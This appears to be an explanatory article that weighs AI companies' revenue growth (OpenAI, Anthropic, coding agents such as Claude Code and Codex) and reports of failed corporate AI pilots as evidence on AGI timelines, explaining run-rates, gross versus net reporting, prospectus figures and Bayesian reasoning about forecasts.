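# AI company revenue growth and failed corporate AI pilots as evidence on AGI timelines

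## The two signals and the question they bear on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do, and an AGI timeline is a forecast of when it will arrive. The evidence forecasters argue over includes how fast AI companies' revenue grows and whether the companies that buy AI get a return on their spending. In August 2025, both kinds of evidence made the news in the same week and seemed to support opposite conclusions.

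In *MIT report*, published in a Fortune newsletter on 18 August, Estrada (2025) wrote that 95% of corporate generative AI pilots were failing, with little or no measurable effect on profit. The figure came from a project at the MIT Media Lab called NANDA, whose report *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) put the share of organisations getting "zero return" at 95%. On 20 August OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said on CNBC that the company had taken in $1 billion of revenue in July, its first month at that level, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI Can't Get Enough Compute Even With $1B Revenue in July*. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles AI companies' financial figures from public sources, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $13 billion by August, up from $2 billion at the end of 2023. Anthropic was smaller but growing faster, with annualised revenue rising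 from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to over $5 billion by August, according to its announcement of a funding round (Anthropic, 2025).

Technology shares fell that week. Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, wrote that the supposed reasons were the NANDA study and a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a bubble in privately held AI start-ups. Kahn himself thought investors were looking for an excuse to sell. In a short item later in the newsletter, he also noted the billion-dollar month Friar had reported.

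### Who expects AGI soon, and who does not

Shorter-timeline forecasters expect AGI within a few years. One such group, the AI Futures Project, uses AI company revenue as one of three ways to date the automation of coding in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the group, expects superintelligence in 2027, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Patel recently moved to a shorter timeline too. Earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he forecast AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

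Longer-timeline forecasters expect AGI to take a decade or much more. The median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) was AGI by 2050. Ege Erdil, the researcher who opposed Kokotajlo in the debate Patel hosted, has a median of 2040 for full automation. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gives no such date, but he argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

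People mean different things by AGI, and some forecasts don't define it. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the forecasts in his 2026 *State of AI Report* with "AGI 2027" and no definition, which led Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, to ask how anyone would grade it a year later. But differing definitions don't explain the gap. According to Lee, the expert panel with the 2050 median defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. The AI Futures Project means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Apart from the cap on cost, that is the stricter standard, yet the group expects AGI sooner. Some of the gap may be due to a condition on the group's forecasts, which cover only a world in which development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

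The shorter timelines also don't come only from people with something to sell. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. AI company leaders overestimated it, but only a little. Todd's scores cover forecasts of how fast capabilities would improve in that period, which are much easier to check than a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

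### What the figures count

Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually the latest month times twelve. OpenAI's July revenue of $1 billion gives a run-rate of $12 billion, close to Epoch AI's figure of $13 billion. Recognised revenue is the revenue a company books for a period under accounting rules, as in a securities filing. The two measures agree when sales are flat but differ when sales are growing fast, because a run-rate extends the latest month, which is also the highest so far, to a whole year.

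OpenAI's first half of 2025 shows how far run-rate can differ from actual revenue. The company put its run-rate at $10 billion as of June, up from about $5.5 billion the previous December, according to the Daily Sabah's *OpenAI says its annualized revenue hits $10 billion* (2025). Six months at the June rate would bring in $5 billion, but *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025), which draws on the company's disclosures to shareholders, reports revenue of about $4.3 billion for the half. Both figures can be accurate, because a run-rate that climbs steadily from $5.5 billion to $10 billion over six months brings in just under $4 billion, and some of the rest of the $4.3 billion may be licensing revenue, which OpenAI left out of the run-rate.

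The gap between run-rate and actual revenue widens as growth speeds up. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on preliminary figures, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Four such quarters would total about $46 billion. Its run-rate at the end of July was above $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). Forecasters like run-rates because they show changes of direction early. But a run-rate is one month's sales multiplied by twelve, and customers have not committed to the other eleven months. A firm that tries a tool in July and drops it in September counts the same in July's figure as one that stays for years.

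On the buyers' side, most of the confusion comes from the word "fail." A pilot is a limited trial of an AI tool inside a company, before any decision to use it widely. A production deployment is the regular use of that tool in the company's real work. A measurable return is a gain in profit or a cut in cost that the company can attribute to the project. A tool can be in production for years without producing a measurable return. A vice-president of procurement at a large pharmaceutical company told Challapally and colleagues that a tool might help the team work faster and get scientists their equipment sooner, but asked how anyone could justify it to the chief executive if it changed neither revenue nor any cost the company measured.

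Surveys have defined "failure" differently. Kahn compared the 95% with two older results. Capgemini, a consulting firm, found in 2023 that 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. A pilot still running after a year would count towards the first figure but not the second. Challapally and colleagues used a third standard, counting a specialised tool as successfully implemented only if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) objected that a project that only breaks even is a failure by this standard, and pointed out that most of the organisations in the 95% had never piloted a specialised tool.

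### Progress and diffusion

Progress here means improvement in the technology, as when a new model does something the old one could not. Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through firms and jobs. A date for AGI is a forecast about progress, but revenue and pilot results depend on both progress and diffusion. Separating the two effects requires further evidence.

Suppose a software company with 1,000 engineers pays for a coding assistant by usage. In one case, the number of engineers using it grows from 100 in January to 400 in December while the model stays the same, and the vendor's monthly revenue from the company quadruples. In a second case, the number of users stays at 100, but in the spring the vendor releases a model that can finish whole tasks instead of single lines, and each engineer gives it four times as much work. Revenue also quadruples, but only the second case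 is a reason to think AGI is closer.

In real companies, revenue grows through model progress and diffusion at once, and progress often sets off diffusion. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, written for Epoch AI, recall that GPT-3, which OpenAI sold before ChatGPT, earned the company at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 raised OpenAI's annualised revenue to $1 billion in 2023. It is unclear how much of that growth came from a better model and how much from giving the public a chat window. You and Bye think progress and diffusion have both played a large part in the industry's growth since then. If models stopped improving tomorrow, they expect revenue would almost certainly keep rising for a while. They leave open whether each new level of capability starts its own diffusion curve, so that further progress keeps bringing growth,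 or whether demand for frontier AI in general saturates.

The evidence from failed pilots is just as mixed, and readers of the same study disagree about its main finding. Challapally and colleagues blamed a "learning gap", which they attributed largely to the tools, most of which do not retain feedback, adapt to context or improve over time. That is a limit of the technology that someone would have to invent a way past. Kahn described the learning gap as people and organisations not understanding how to use the tools or design work around them. That is slow diffusion, which would hold back even a perfect model, so on this reading a failed pilot is evidence about management and has almost no bearing on when AGI arrives. Estrada reported the gap as one in "both tools and organizations".

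Both sides accept that there is a delay between invention and use. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) compares AI with steam engines and semiconductors, which produced large economic value only after firms had put them to use at scale. A company selling AI has an interest in that comparison, since it suggests that weak returns today will be followed by larger ones. But Narayanan, who has no such interest, also expects a long period of adaptation.

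### When an observation favours one view

An observation favours one view only if people holding the two views would have expected different things. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, put loosely. Put exactly:

odds on a short timeline afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if AGI is near ÷ chance of the observation if AGI is far)

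Suppose someone starts out thinking AGI is equally likely to be a few years away or decades away. She judges that surveys in 2025 had a 90% chance of finding most pilots without a measurable return if AGI is a few years away, and a 95% chance if it is decades away. When the surveys do find this, her probability for the short timeline falls from 50% to a little under 49%. If she had judged the chances to be 30% and 90%, it would have fallen to 25%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a striking statistic can be very informative about corporate software and still be nearly worthless as evidence on AGI timelines, because it may be about as likely under either timeline.

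The two sides also overlap more than their headline dates suggest. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, that Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and that neither man considers this a huge difference. People whose forecasts are this close will usually be surprised by the same results. Almost anyone can explain afterward why a result fits their view, so results should be judged against what each side expected, or would have had to expect, beforehand.

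Suppose an insurer tries out an AI claims assistant in early 2025. The assistant drafts decent letters but forgets every correction by the next session, and after six months the insurer drops it. This would not surprise forecasters with either longer or shorter timelines. Those with longer timelines think insurers take years to rebuild their procedures, and that AI may take many more years to gain the ability to learn on the job. Those who expect AGI in 2028 still expect the AI of early 2025 to fall short of it, and being unable to learn from users is one way it could. Patel (2026) holds this combination of views. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he answered critics of his 2030 forecast by saying he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and that this impairs their productivity. The insurer's failure would favor one side only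 if the other had expected the models of early 2025 to handle claims already, or if the same fault persisted in later models that shorter-timeline forecasters had expected to be free of it.

Suppose the insurer's programmers adopt a coding agent, an AI system that reads, writes, runs and tests code over many steps with little supervision, and their spending on it rises tenfold in a year. Shorter-timeline forecasters expected something like this, because they think AI is on its way to doing whole jobs and software is an early one. Longer-timeline forecasters can expect it too, because a useful tool has reached people who like new tools and can test its output, and successful software spreads quickly from a small base before its market fills up. OpenAI's revenue growth up to August 2025 is consistent with both views. Epoch AI estimates that its revenue grew at an annual rate of nearly fourteenfold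 during most of 2023 and about threefold after that, which is still extraordinary but a sharp slowdown.

The size and duration of the growth could distinguish the views, though growth alone does not. You and Bye thought it natural to expect that an industry this large could not keep tripling or quadrupling every year, and they found the acceleration of 2026 astonishing. They offer two readings: a temporary spurt as coding agents passed a threshold of usefulness, or a sign that AI is on a path to automate the whole economy. They calculate, very naively, that if revenue keeps tripling every year, the frontier companies' revenue would match today's world economy in about six years, so at some point growth has to slow or the economy has to change radically. Even a slowdown would need careful interpretation, because a fall from tenfold to fivefold growth would surprise neither side. The *Q2.5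 2026 timelines update* expects Anthropic's growth, which has been tenfold a year for several years, to slow soon, and uses five- to sevenfold as its median for the current rate.

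## Revenue: what company figures and filings show

Until late October 2026, the public knew OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue mainly through run-rates that executives announced or insiders passed to reporters. Anthropic first published accounts on 26 October, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added figures for a third quarter on 2 November. OpenAI is still private, and most news of its finances comes from leaks.

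### Run-rates from 2023 to late 2026

The early figures are the roughest. Epoch AI gathered them from press reports and, in its modelling, assumed each could be off by about 30% in either direction. One of them, $1.6 billion for OpenAI at the end of 2023, matches the figure that Heeter, Efrati and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Tops $1.6 Billion as Customers Shrug Off CEO Drama*, citing two people with knowledge of it. That figure is the previous month's revenue times 12, so it reflects revenue a month earlier than its date. This may partly explain why Epoch AI's later series has OpenAI at $2 billion by the same point.

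Anthropic's latest figure comes from a second amendment to its prospectus, filed on 10 November and analysed in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI gave its figure for the end of September on a call, according to *曝 OpenAI 今年 Q4 营收未能跟上内部目标* (杨, 2026). For the end of November there is only a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources, which *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarises.

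| Company | Date | Run-rate | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Start of 2023 | $0.21 billion | Press reports, via Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | August 2023 | $1 billion | Press reports, via Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | $1.6 billion | Two insiders, to Heeter and colleagues |
| OpenAI | June 2024 | $3.4 billion | Press reports, via Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | December 2024 | $5.5 billion | OpenAI, via the Daily Sabah |
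| OpenAI | June 2025 | $10 billion | OpenAI, via the Daily Sabah |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | $13 billion | Public sources, via Epoch AI |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Over $40 billion | You and Bye |
| OpenAI | End of September 2026 | About $50 billion | OpenAI on a call, via 杨 |
| OpenAI | End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Anonymous sources, via Forlini |
| Anthropic | October 2023 | $0.1 billion | Press reports, via Epoch AI |
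| Anthropic | January 2025 | $0.9 billion | Press reports, via Epoch AI |
| Anthropic | August 2025 | Over $5 billion | Anthropic, announcing a funding round |
| Anthropic | End of 2025 | $9 billion | You and Bye |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | $30 billion | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $47 billion | The Cyprus Mail |
| Anthropic | End of July 2026 | Above $65 billion | Unnamed source, via the Cyprus Mail |
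| Anthropic | End of September 2026 | About $71 billion | Calculation by Ehsan |
| Anthropic | End of October 2026 | About $81 billion | Anthropic's second amendment, via Ehsan |

On these figures, Anthropic's run-rate rose about 800-fold in three years, or a little over ninefold a year. OpenAI's run-rate started higher and roughly tripled in each of the two years to August 2026. Anthropic overtook it around April 2026.

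Part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with a bigger rival, OpenAI. To remove that effect, You and Bye add the two companies' revenue together. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. It grew by a factor of about three in 2024, more than four in 2025, and three and a half in under eight months of 2026. The combined figure is better for judging AI in general because it doesn't rise when a customer moves from OpenAI to Anthropic.

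### Why a $9 billion run-rate goes with $4.6 billion of revenue

Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of $9 billion but recognised $4.6 billion in revenue for the year. The prospectus and its first amendment show the gap quarter by quarter. The figures here come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, and Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Those for the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 were calculated by subtraction from figures for longer periods.

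| Period | Recognised revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.38 billion | |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | About $2.1 billion | About 50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | About 130% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

The opening run-rate was about $1 billion, so monthly sales rose from some $83 million to about $750 million over the year. If they had grown by the same percentage every month, the year's revenue would follow from a short formula, in which ln is the natural logarithm:

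year's revenue = (closing run-rate − opening run-rate) ÷ ln(closing run-rate ÷ opening run-rate)

For a run-rate that grows steadily from $1 billion to $9 billion, this gives 8 ÷ 2.2, or about $3.6 billion in revenue. Anthropic took in $1 billion more because much of its growth came early. Its run-rate had passed $5 billion by August, when steady growth would have brought it to about $4 billion.

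The same formula shows why this gap hardly matters at ordinary companies. A firm that grows 20% in a year recognises revenue equal to about 91% of its closing run-rate, compared with 61% for a firm that triples and 40% for one that grows ninefold. The gap had nearly closed by the third quarter of 2026, with Anthropic growing more slowly. Its revenue for that quarter, multiplied by four, was $67.8 billion, against a run-rate of about $71 billion on the quarter's last day.

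Ehsan explains that Anthropic calculates its run-rate by multiplying customers' usage fees from the latest 28 days by 13, then adding monthly subscription fees times 12. Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, and their equal length removes the difference between long and short months. But any change in usage fees from one period to the next changes the run-rate by 13 times as much. The run-rate rose by $10 billion in October, and if all of that came from usage, customers spent about $770 million more in one 28-day period than in the one before.

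In the filing, Anthropic warns that the figure has not been independently verified, that holidays can affect it, and that it can include money from customers the company later finds to have broken its usage policies. OpenAI's method seems similar. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company combines income from active subscriptions with a year's projected usage. But OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its figure, and other companies have annualised revenue from a quarter or even a single day.

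### Gross and net reporting

Many companies buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which keeps part of the price. Gross reporting counts the full price the customer pays as the AI company's revenue, while net reporting counts only the AI company's share. If a bank buys $100 worth of model use and the provider keeps $30, the AI company books $100 of revenue and a $30 expense under gross reporting. Under net reporting it books $70 of revenue, which leaves its profit the same.

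Anthropic reports gross revenue and OpenAI reports net revenue, as You and Bye point out, so Anthropic's revenue looks larger relative to OpenAI's than it would if both companies used the same method.

In September 2026, press reports put OpenAI's run-rate at nearly $70 billion, and days later the company gave investors a figure of about $50 billion. A change from gross to net reporting would account for the gap, which would otherwise imply that OpenAI had lost over a quarter of its business within a week. For example, if OpenAI received a fifth of what customers pay through resellers (an invented share), then $45 billion of direct sales and $25 billion of sales through resellers would come to $70 billion gross and $50 billion net. OpenAI won't describe its method, so outsiders can't confirm this explanation.

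If it is, Anthropic's lead is much smaller than the headlines suggest. Anthropic's run-rate at the end of September was about $71 billion, which is 40% more than the lower figure for OpenAI, $50 billion, but about the same as the higher one, nearly $70 billion.

The difference between gross and net reporting affects growth rates less, as long as each company keeps to one method and sells a steady share through resellers. But if customers switch from buying directly to buying through a cloud provider, net revenue falls while gross revenue stays the same. Gross revenue is the better measure of what the world will pay for AI, because it counts everything the customer spends. Net revenue is closer to what the AI company has left to spend on its next model. The combined total of $105 billion includes both gross and net figures.

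### The slowdown of late 2026

*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion of added quarterly revenue in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third, so the slowdown was more than the drop in percentage growth that tends to happen as a company gets bigger.

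Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was still more than twelve times its level a year earlier. Its quarterly growth of 47% was close to the roughly 50% of late 2025, so the company had returned to an earlier pace after two exceptional quarters. This fits one of the explanations You and Bye offered for the acceleration, that it was a temporary spurt. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.6-fold in a year, a little below the AI Futures Project's median of five- to sevenfold.

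The run-rates suggest a sharper slowdown. Anthropic's run-rate rose at most 9% in two months, from above $65 billion at the end of July to about $71 billion at the end of September. It then rose 14% in October alone. Three months at October's pace would produce growth of 48%, about the same as in the third quarter, but the run-rate rose by no more than 25% from the end of July to the end of October. The case that Anthropic's growth has recovered therefore relies heavily on one 28-day window. Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline over time, and warns in the second amendment that its run-rate growth could slow sharply.

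The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought growth would probably pick up again in the fourth quarter. He attributed the weak summer largely to a temporary dip in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. People disliked several versions of its Opus model, he wrote, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. He also mentioned claims that customers use less AI in the summer. If he is right, the slowdown has little to do with overall demand for AI. OpenAI's third quarter is only loosely consistent with that. Its revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to 杨, about the same growth rate as Anthropic's.

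OpenAI's growth then slowed as well. The Wall Street Journal first reported this on 3 December 2026, and the other accounts repeat its report. Its anonymous sources put OpenAI's run-rate at the end of November at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal plan. That implies a plan of a little over $60 billion. The sources blamed the poor reception of GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, and Landymore adds that customers had not increased their spending on OpenAI's products. OpenAI replied that its enterprise run-rate had doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising business was growing quickly. Its reply to Forlini did not address October and November.

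Two months of flat run-rate are weak evidence, and a missed sales plan is even weaker, because OpenAI's plans reflect its managers' high hopes. OpenAI had already missed several monthly sales targets by April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), and its run-rate then rose from roughly $25 billion that spring to $50 billion in September. The flat run-rate will be easy to miss in the company's next results. If it stays at $50 billion through December, OpenAI will take in about $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, even though sales will not have grown since September.

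The two companies' combined figure is more relevant to AGI timelines than either company's own. At the end of October it was about $131 billion, 25% above the August total roughly three months before. You and Bye roughly calculate that it had doubled in about four months earlier in the year, but they caution against taking such calculations literally because the dates and amounts are uncertain. By late 2026 the two companies were also losing some business to others. Forlini reports that Google's Neon model was gaining market share and that Amazon had just released a well-received open model. Even so, growth in the combined total has clearly slowed since the first half of 2026. It is too early to say whether it has fallen below the threefold annual rate of 2024.

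### Operating results and the cost of computing

Revenue this large could still be misleading if the companies earned it by selling AI for less than it costs to run. Anthropic's accounts give some evidence on this. It lost $693 million in the first half of 2026 despite an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million.

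Anthropic attributes the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts, and to $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company's own adjusted margin, which also leaves out stock-based pay, was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before.

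The headline net losses are much larger but are a poor measure of the business's performance. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment. Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. When the company's value rose, so did the value of the shares it owed the lenders, and accounting rules treat that rise as a loss. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half.

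It is more useful to split Anthropic's computing costs between serving customers and developing new models. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion, about 15% of revenue, on computing to serve customers in the first half of 2026. It spent four times as much, $9.7 billion, on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. The cost of serving customers had risen 135% in a year, which implies that it was around $1 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue had risen about 1,300% from $1.16 billion over the same period. So in 2025 Anthropic was selling model use for little more than the cost of the computing, and by 2026 customers were paying several times that cost. On these numbers, Anthropic's revenue growth in 2026 did not come from selling below cost, at least on average, though some heavy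 users on flat subscriptions may still cost more than they pay.

OpenAI's position is weaker and less clear. According to 杨, its adjusted operating margin improved from −150% in the second quarter to −109% in the third, when it still spent more than two dollars for every dollar of revenue. Because revenue rose by nearly half, the adjusted loss still grew, from about $10 billion to about $11 billion. Landymore gives a quarterly operating loss of $13.5 billion, which presumably includes costs that the adjusted figure leaves out. Forlini cites a report that the company expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, and a source who says it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. None of these figures separates the cost of serving customers from the cost of research, so they don't show how much of OpenAI's revenue depends on prices below cost.

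Both companies need future revenue to pay for computing. Anthropic's computing commitments stood at $895.4 billion in the first amendment, with $70 billion due within twelve months. A year of revenue at the third quarter's level would fall slightly short of that $70 billion. The second amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion, of which Anthropic expects to incur about half by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). The commitments show that Anthropic's managers expect much more growth and have staked the company on it, but they are a poor guide to whether that growth will come.

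### Usage fees and falling prices

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic itself has. About 80% of its first-half revenue, $13.1 billion, came from customers who paid by usage rather than through a fixed subscription. Kahn reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than it took in during the second quarter alone. It has been offering discounts to companies that sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend.

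Usage pricing makes Anthropic's revenue respond quickly to changes in demand. A company that pays for 500 software seats may keep paying until the contract ends, even if half the seats go unused. Under usage pricing, a team that stops using the model stops adding to the bill the same day. However, AI companies meter use in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so revenue can also rise because a model uses more tokens on the same job, without necessarily producing a better result. Much of the usage growth came from coding agents, which work in long sessions of many steps.

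Price cuts, by contrast, lowered revenue growth. Anthropic told investors that lower prices on new models, together with contract discounts, reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. If prices had stayed the same and customers had used just as much, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, so price cuts explain only a small part of the fall from 144%. Even the five-point difference is probably an overestimate, since customers would have used less at the higher prices.

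OpenAI cut some prices much further. In 2026 it reduced the price of one model, Terra, by 80%, according to Gizmodo. At the lower price, customers have to use five times as much of the model for OpenAI to earn the same revenue from it. Terra's share of OpenAI's sales is not public, so the effect on total revenue is unknown. But when prices fall this fast, revenue understates growth in use, so two months of flat revenue do not mean that use was flat.

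### What customers' payments can show

The accounts establish that customers are willing to pay for AI. Over the year to September 2026, the number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900. Of these, more than 1,900 spent over $1 million and about 250 spent over $10 million, as Rijo reports. Companies that spend this much usually expect the AI to be worth at least its price. Most of the revenue is consumption-based, so many of these customers chose to keep spending when they could have cut back at any point.

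An AI company's revenue doesn't show whether its customers earned a measurable return, because they pay before any return arrives. Suppose a retailer pays Anthropic $2 million in a year for AI for its software team. The team ships more features, but shoppers barely notice and profit stays the same. Anthropic's revenue is $2 million higher, just as it would be if the features had brought in $20 million of extra profit. Revenue is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what customers gain. It can include a lot of spending that never pays off, and it leaves out any value customers get beyond the price.

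Continued payment is better evidence than a first purchase, since buyers who renew have had time to see what the tool does. But they may renew for reasons other than profit. The head of the software team in the example might keep the AI because her engineers like it and work faster with it, or because she doesn't want to be the manager who took it away. Anthropic's total also doesn't separate established firms from start-ups that pay for AI with investors' money.

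The missing information about returns matters less for AGI forecasts than for investors. If the retailer's engineers hand whole tasks to the model, that is evidence that the model has improved, whether or not the features sell. But company revenue totals aren't broken down by task, so forecasters can't tell from them whether revenue grew because the models improved or because more people used them.

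## Coding agents: where much of the growth came from

Software is the one kind of work where outsiders can follow AI spending in some detail. Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) estimate in *TokenBudgeting* that coding brings in over 70% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue run-rate. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its model of the AI industry to investors. Their estimate covers OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding products and other firms' products that run on the two companies' models.

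### How one request becomes millions of tokens

A coding agent connects the kind of model used in a chatbot to a program that runs the commands the model writes. If an engineer asks it to fix a bug, the model might first write a command to search the code for a function's name. The program runs the search and returns the result, and the model writes its next command. The model continues this way, opening files, editing them, running tests and reading the error messages, until the tests pass or the agent stops without fixing the bug.

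The model remembers nothing between steps, so the program sends it the record of the whole task each time. If the record starts at S tokens and every step adds A more, then over n steps:

tokens read = n × S + A × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

The numbers in this example are invented. In a chat, the model reads a 500-token question and writes a 500-token answer. An agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens, of which the model writes 500. Because the model rereads the whole record at each step, it reads 2.95 million tokens and writes 25,000. Together that is about 3,000 times the chat's total. The difference in cost is smaller, because providers usually give a large discount on text the model has just read. If that text costs a tenth of the normal price and text the model writes costs five times the normal price, the task costs about 170 times as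 much as the chat. In a 100-step task, the model would read 10.9 million tokens, nearly four times as many as in 50 steps, unless the agent shortened its record along the way.

A customer's bill under usage pricing is therefore a product of four things:

spending = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × price per token

A company that buys chat subscriptions spends more mainly by adding users. With agents, spending can also rise when the same engineers assign more or longer tasks. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* said this helps drive Anthropic's revenue, as customers run more agents for more steps and use more tokens per task.

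The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that he used $2,180 worth of tokens at list prices in 30 days, on two subscriptions that cost him $200 in total. He considers himself a moderately heavy user. Typical use is much lower, at $150 to $250 per developer per month for Claude Code, according to Anthropic's documentation, cited by Huang and colleagues.

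Wallstreetcn's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Claude Enterprise users who did not use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Enterprise users who did use Claude Code spent about 20 times as much, or somewhat under $1,500. This multiple compares individual users, not companies, and covers only the heaviest Claude Code users, though the article's own summary applies it to Claude Code users in general.

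The prospectus also gives Anthropic's net revenue retention, which is what last year's customers spend now as a percentage of what they spent then. Excluding individual subscribers, it was about 900% at the end of September 2026. Third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its level a year earlier, so perhaps three-quarters of it came from customers Anthropic already had then. Some of those customers gave the tools to more staff and some delegated more work per person, but the percentage does not show how much growth came from each.

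### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview in February 2025 and to the general public in May. That December, the company announced that Claude Code's run-rate revenue had passed $1 billion, according to Verity News, and in February 2026 it put the figure above $2.5 billion. Later figures come from outside the company. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) gives a series that uses estimates by the data firm TickerTrends for July and August.

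Most public figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are user counts. Codex had a slow start in 2025. It began 2026 with about 600,000 weekly users, and from January to March it had less than a quarter as many as Claude Code, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026). OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number above 5 million in June. On 9 July OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.6, merged the Codex app into ChatGPT's desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. Codex and ChatGPT Work together passed 8 million weekly users within days, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*.

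Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has grown in the same way while buying much of its AI from other companies. Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack* estimates its annualised revenue at $4 billion in May 2026. IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026) puts the figure near $2.6 billion when SpaceX agreed to buy the company for $60 billion.

| Product | Date | Level | Source |
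|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | December 2025 | Over $1 billion run-rate | Anthropic, via Verity News |
| Claude Code | February 2026 | Over $2.5 billion | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | End of March 2026 | Over $6 billion | DoNews |
| Claude Code | End of April 2026 | Over $10 billion | DoNews |
| Claude Code | June 2026 | Over $14 billion | DoNews |
| Claude Code | 10 August 2026 | $15.1 billion | TickerTrends, via DoNews |
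| Cursor | End of 2024 | About $0.1 billion | Sacra |
| Cursor | March 2025 | $0.2 billion | Sacra |
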